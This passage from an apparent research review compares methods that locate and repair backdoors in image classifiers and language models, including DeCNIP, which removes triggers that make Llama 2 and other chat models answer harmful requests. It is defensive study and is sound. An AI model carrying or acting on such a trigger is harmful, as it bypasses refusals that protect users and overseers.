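| Before repair | 97.3 and 86.1 | 94.5 and 85.6 | 94.6 and 90.7 |
| AI-Lancet | 0 and 24.4 | 7.2 and 86.6 | 0.2 and 14.5 |
| CARE | 2.0 and 74.5 | 2.1 and 87.0 | 94.6 and 88.2 |
| SHARPEN | 0.9 and 85.6 | 1.0 and 84.4 | 0.2 and 80.4 |

Both networks sort images into ten classes, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time. After AI-Lancet's repair, the VGG16 was right only 14.5% of the time. The patch no longer worked because the network could barely classify images. On the warped images, however, AI-Lancet removed most of the backdoor without reducing accuracy. CARE did well on VGG13 but left the backdoor in the larger VGG16 unchanged.

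These figures may be unreliable, because they come from the developers of a competing method and a few of the published changes are impossible. For example, AI-Lancet reportedly raised the success rate of one backdoor by 16% from 92.8%, which would put it above 100%.

### Located, random and lowest-ranked neurons

The SHARPEN experiments do include the control that most repair studies lack. The same search also tried to repair the networks by changing equally many random neurons, and equally many of the neurons ranked least suspicious:

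| Change in the failure | Located neurons | Random neurons | Lowest-ranked neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor success, VGG13 | −99.1% | −0.5% | −0.05% |
| Success of adversarial examples, VGG13 | −95.0% | −0.5% | −0.7% |
| Racial unfairness in predicting income | −90.8% | −36.4% | −16.7% |

None of these repairs lowered accuracy by more than about 3%. Searching over random neurons did almost nothing to repair the backdoor. In Wang and Veitch's experiment on truthfulness, by contrast, the best edit to random attention heads often worked as well as the best edit to located ones.

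The choice of layers may weaken the comparison with random neurons. In the paper's VGG16 example, the two fully connected layers near the output had the highest scores. If the random neurons came from the whole network, some of the located neurons' advantage may come from being near the output, where a change can affect one label without disturbing much else. A comparison with random neurons from the same layers would show whether this is so.

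The adversarial result is also limited, because the researchers made their adversarial examples with the original network. They used one set of these examples for the repair and another for the test. The repaired network resisted examples designed to fool the original, but it might still fail on new ones designed against it.

Changing random neurons reduced unfairness the most, by over a third. Unfairness here is the difference between the network's predictions for different groups of people. This result may mean that many neurons contribute to unfairness, so that adjusting almost any set of them can reduce it. But the income network was also much smaller than the VGG13, so the same number of random neurons would be a larger share of it.

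### Backdoors in language models

Triggers can also draw a language model's attention heads away from the rest of the text. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports that certain heads attend to the text in very similar ways when the trigger is present, and uses this similarity to find suspicious heads. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) switched off heads whose attention had drifted to the trigger. Switching off the most influential type of head improved accuracy by 22.29% on film reviews containing the trigger, so these heads evidently carried part of the backdoor's effect. The experiment was only a test of cause, and the paper does not propose it as a defence.

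Choosing which heads to prune is harder when the trigger is unknown. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2025) compared six ways to choose them. Ranking heads by gradients worked best when the trigger was a sentence structure, but two other strategies worked better when it was a writing style. A user who doesn't know the type of trigger therefore can't tell which strategy will work best.

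Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, studied backdoors that make a chat model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. They compared the activations of whole layers in Llama 2 7B. In the early layers, harmful prompts with the trigger produced activations similar to those from harmful prompts without it. By the middle layers, the activations from prompts with the trigger had moved towards those from harmless prompts.

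Their method, DeCNIP, first searches for text that has the same effect as the unknown trigger. It then averages each neuron's activation over harmless prompts, over harmful prompts, and over harmful prompts with the trigger. The average of the first two serves as the normal level. A neuron counts as critical to the backdoor if the trigger raises it far enough above that level, or in some layers if its sign changes. For Llama 2 7B, the activation has to rise by more than 1 and by more than 25%. Two invented neurons show a problem with this rule:

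| | Harmless | Harmful | Normal level | Harmful with trigger | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Neuron B | 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

The rule selects both neurons, but only A responds to the trigger. B responds to harmful content, whether or not the trigger is present, and is equally active either way. Comparing the same harmful prompts with and without the trigger would exclude B. The rule also misses neurons that the trigger makes less active, even though losing a refusal signal might let a harmful answer through.

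DeCNIP weakens the selected neurons, on average about 0.1% of the model, by multiplying their weights by a small factor. Li and colleagues tested it on five models, each with four kinds of backdoor. Average backdoor success fell from 65.2% to 2.5% with the original triggers and to 2.9% with those the method had found. The models kept about 97% of their performance on average on tests of conversation, coding and following instructions. In Llama 2 70B, backdoor success fell from 56.5% to 7.3%.

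This is an impressive defence but less convincing as evidence about location, because the main experiments include no comparison with equally many random neurons. The comparison with ordinary safety training, which involves no localization, is mixed. Safety training reduced backdoor success to about 3% or less in Gemma 2 9B and both Qwen models. In the two Llama models of similar size, it left backdoor success above 50%, while DeCNIP brought it to 10.5% and 0.2% with the original triggers.

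The selected neurons also do more than serve the backdoor. When Li and colleagues weakened them almost completely, the models' performance on ordinary tasks collapsed. Multiplying the weights by 0.1 gave the best balance. (A table in the paper lists 0.01 instead.)

*ToxScreen* (2026) compares several kinds of pruning, including the removal of random weights, to test whether backdoors are localized. Removing half of the attention heads lowered the success rate of a backdoor that suppressed refusals from about 21% to 10%, and removing half of the feed-forward layers lowered it to about 7%. The models kept roughly three quarters of their score on a test of general knowledge, so this backdoor was somewhat more fragile than their general abilities. A backdoor that changed the sentiment of the text remained after the same pruning and sometimes grew stronger. The paper concludes that this second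 backdoor is "at least as distributed as general capability", so there may be no small part to remove.

### From planted faults to natural ones

A researcher who plants a backdoor knows what the failure is but not which weights carry it, because those depend on training. There is therefore no list of correct neurons to check the located ones against. LACUNA comes closer to allowing such a check, because its researchers choose in advance which parameters will store a fact. With a backdoor, the evidence that the located neurons are the right ones has to come from the repair and from controls such as random neurons.

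Success at repairing backdoors also may not carry over to natural faults. A trigger usually produces the same wrong output for many different inputs, so averaging over those inputs reveals what they share. Natural errors vary more, much as the standout neurons in Rathi and Yu's patching experiment varied from one adversarial image to the next. Levin and colleagues chose filters separately for each natural error, but switching them off corrected at most 12% of the images. This result is not directly comparable with removing a backdoor, because they neither retrained the filters nor searched for better weights, but it gives little reason to expect repairs as clean as the best ones in the backdoor experiments.

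The clean copy of the network that SHARPEN uses for backdoors is also rarely available for natural faults, and some of these faults may not involve a malfunctioning part at all. In one of Levin and colleagues' examples, ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of a great white shark "killer whale" with 78% confidence. They traced the ten most salient filters back to the pixels that made them salient, and found a seal and a boat. Covering the seal only lowered the confidence to 53%, but covering the boat as well corrected the label. When they pasted the same region into 40 other photographs of great white sharks, the probability of "killer whale" rose in 39 of them, by an average of 3.75%.

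Killer whales in the training photographs often appear near man-made structures that look like the boat. The filters may have learned that association accurately, and it would help the network label many real killer whales. Switching the filters off could remove a useful clue along with the error. Training on more photographs of sharks near boats might instead teach the network when the clue does not apply.
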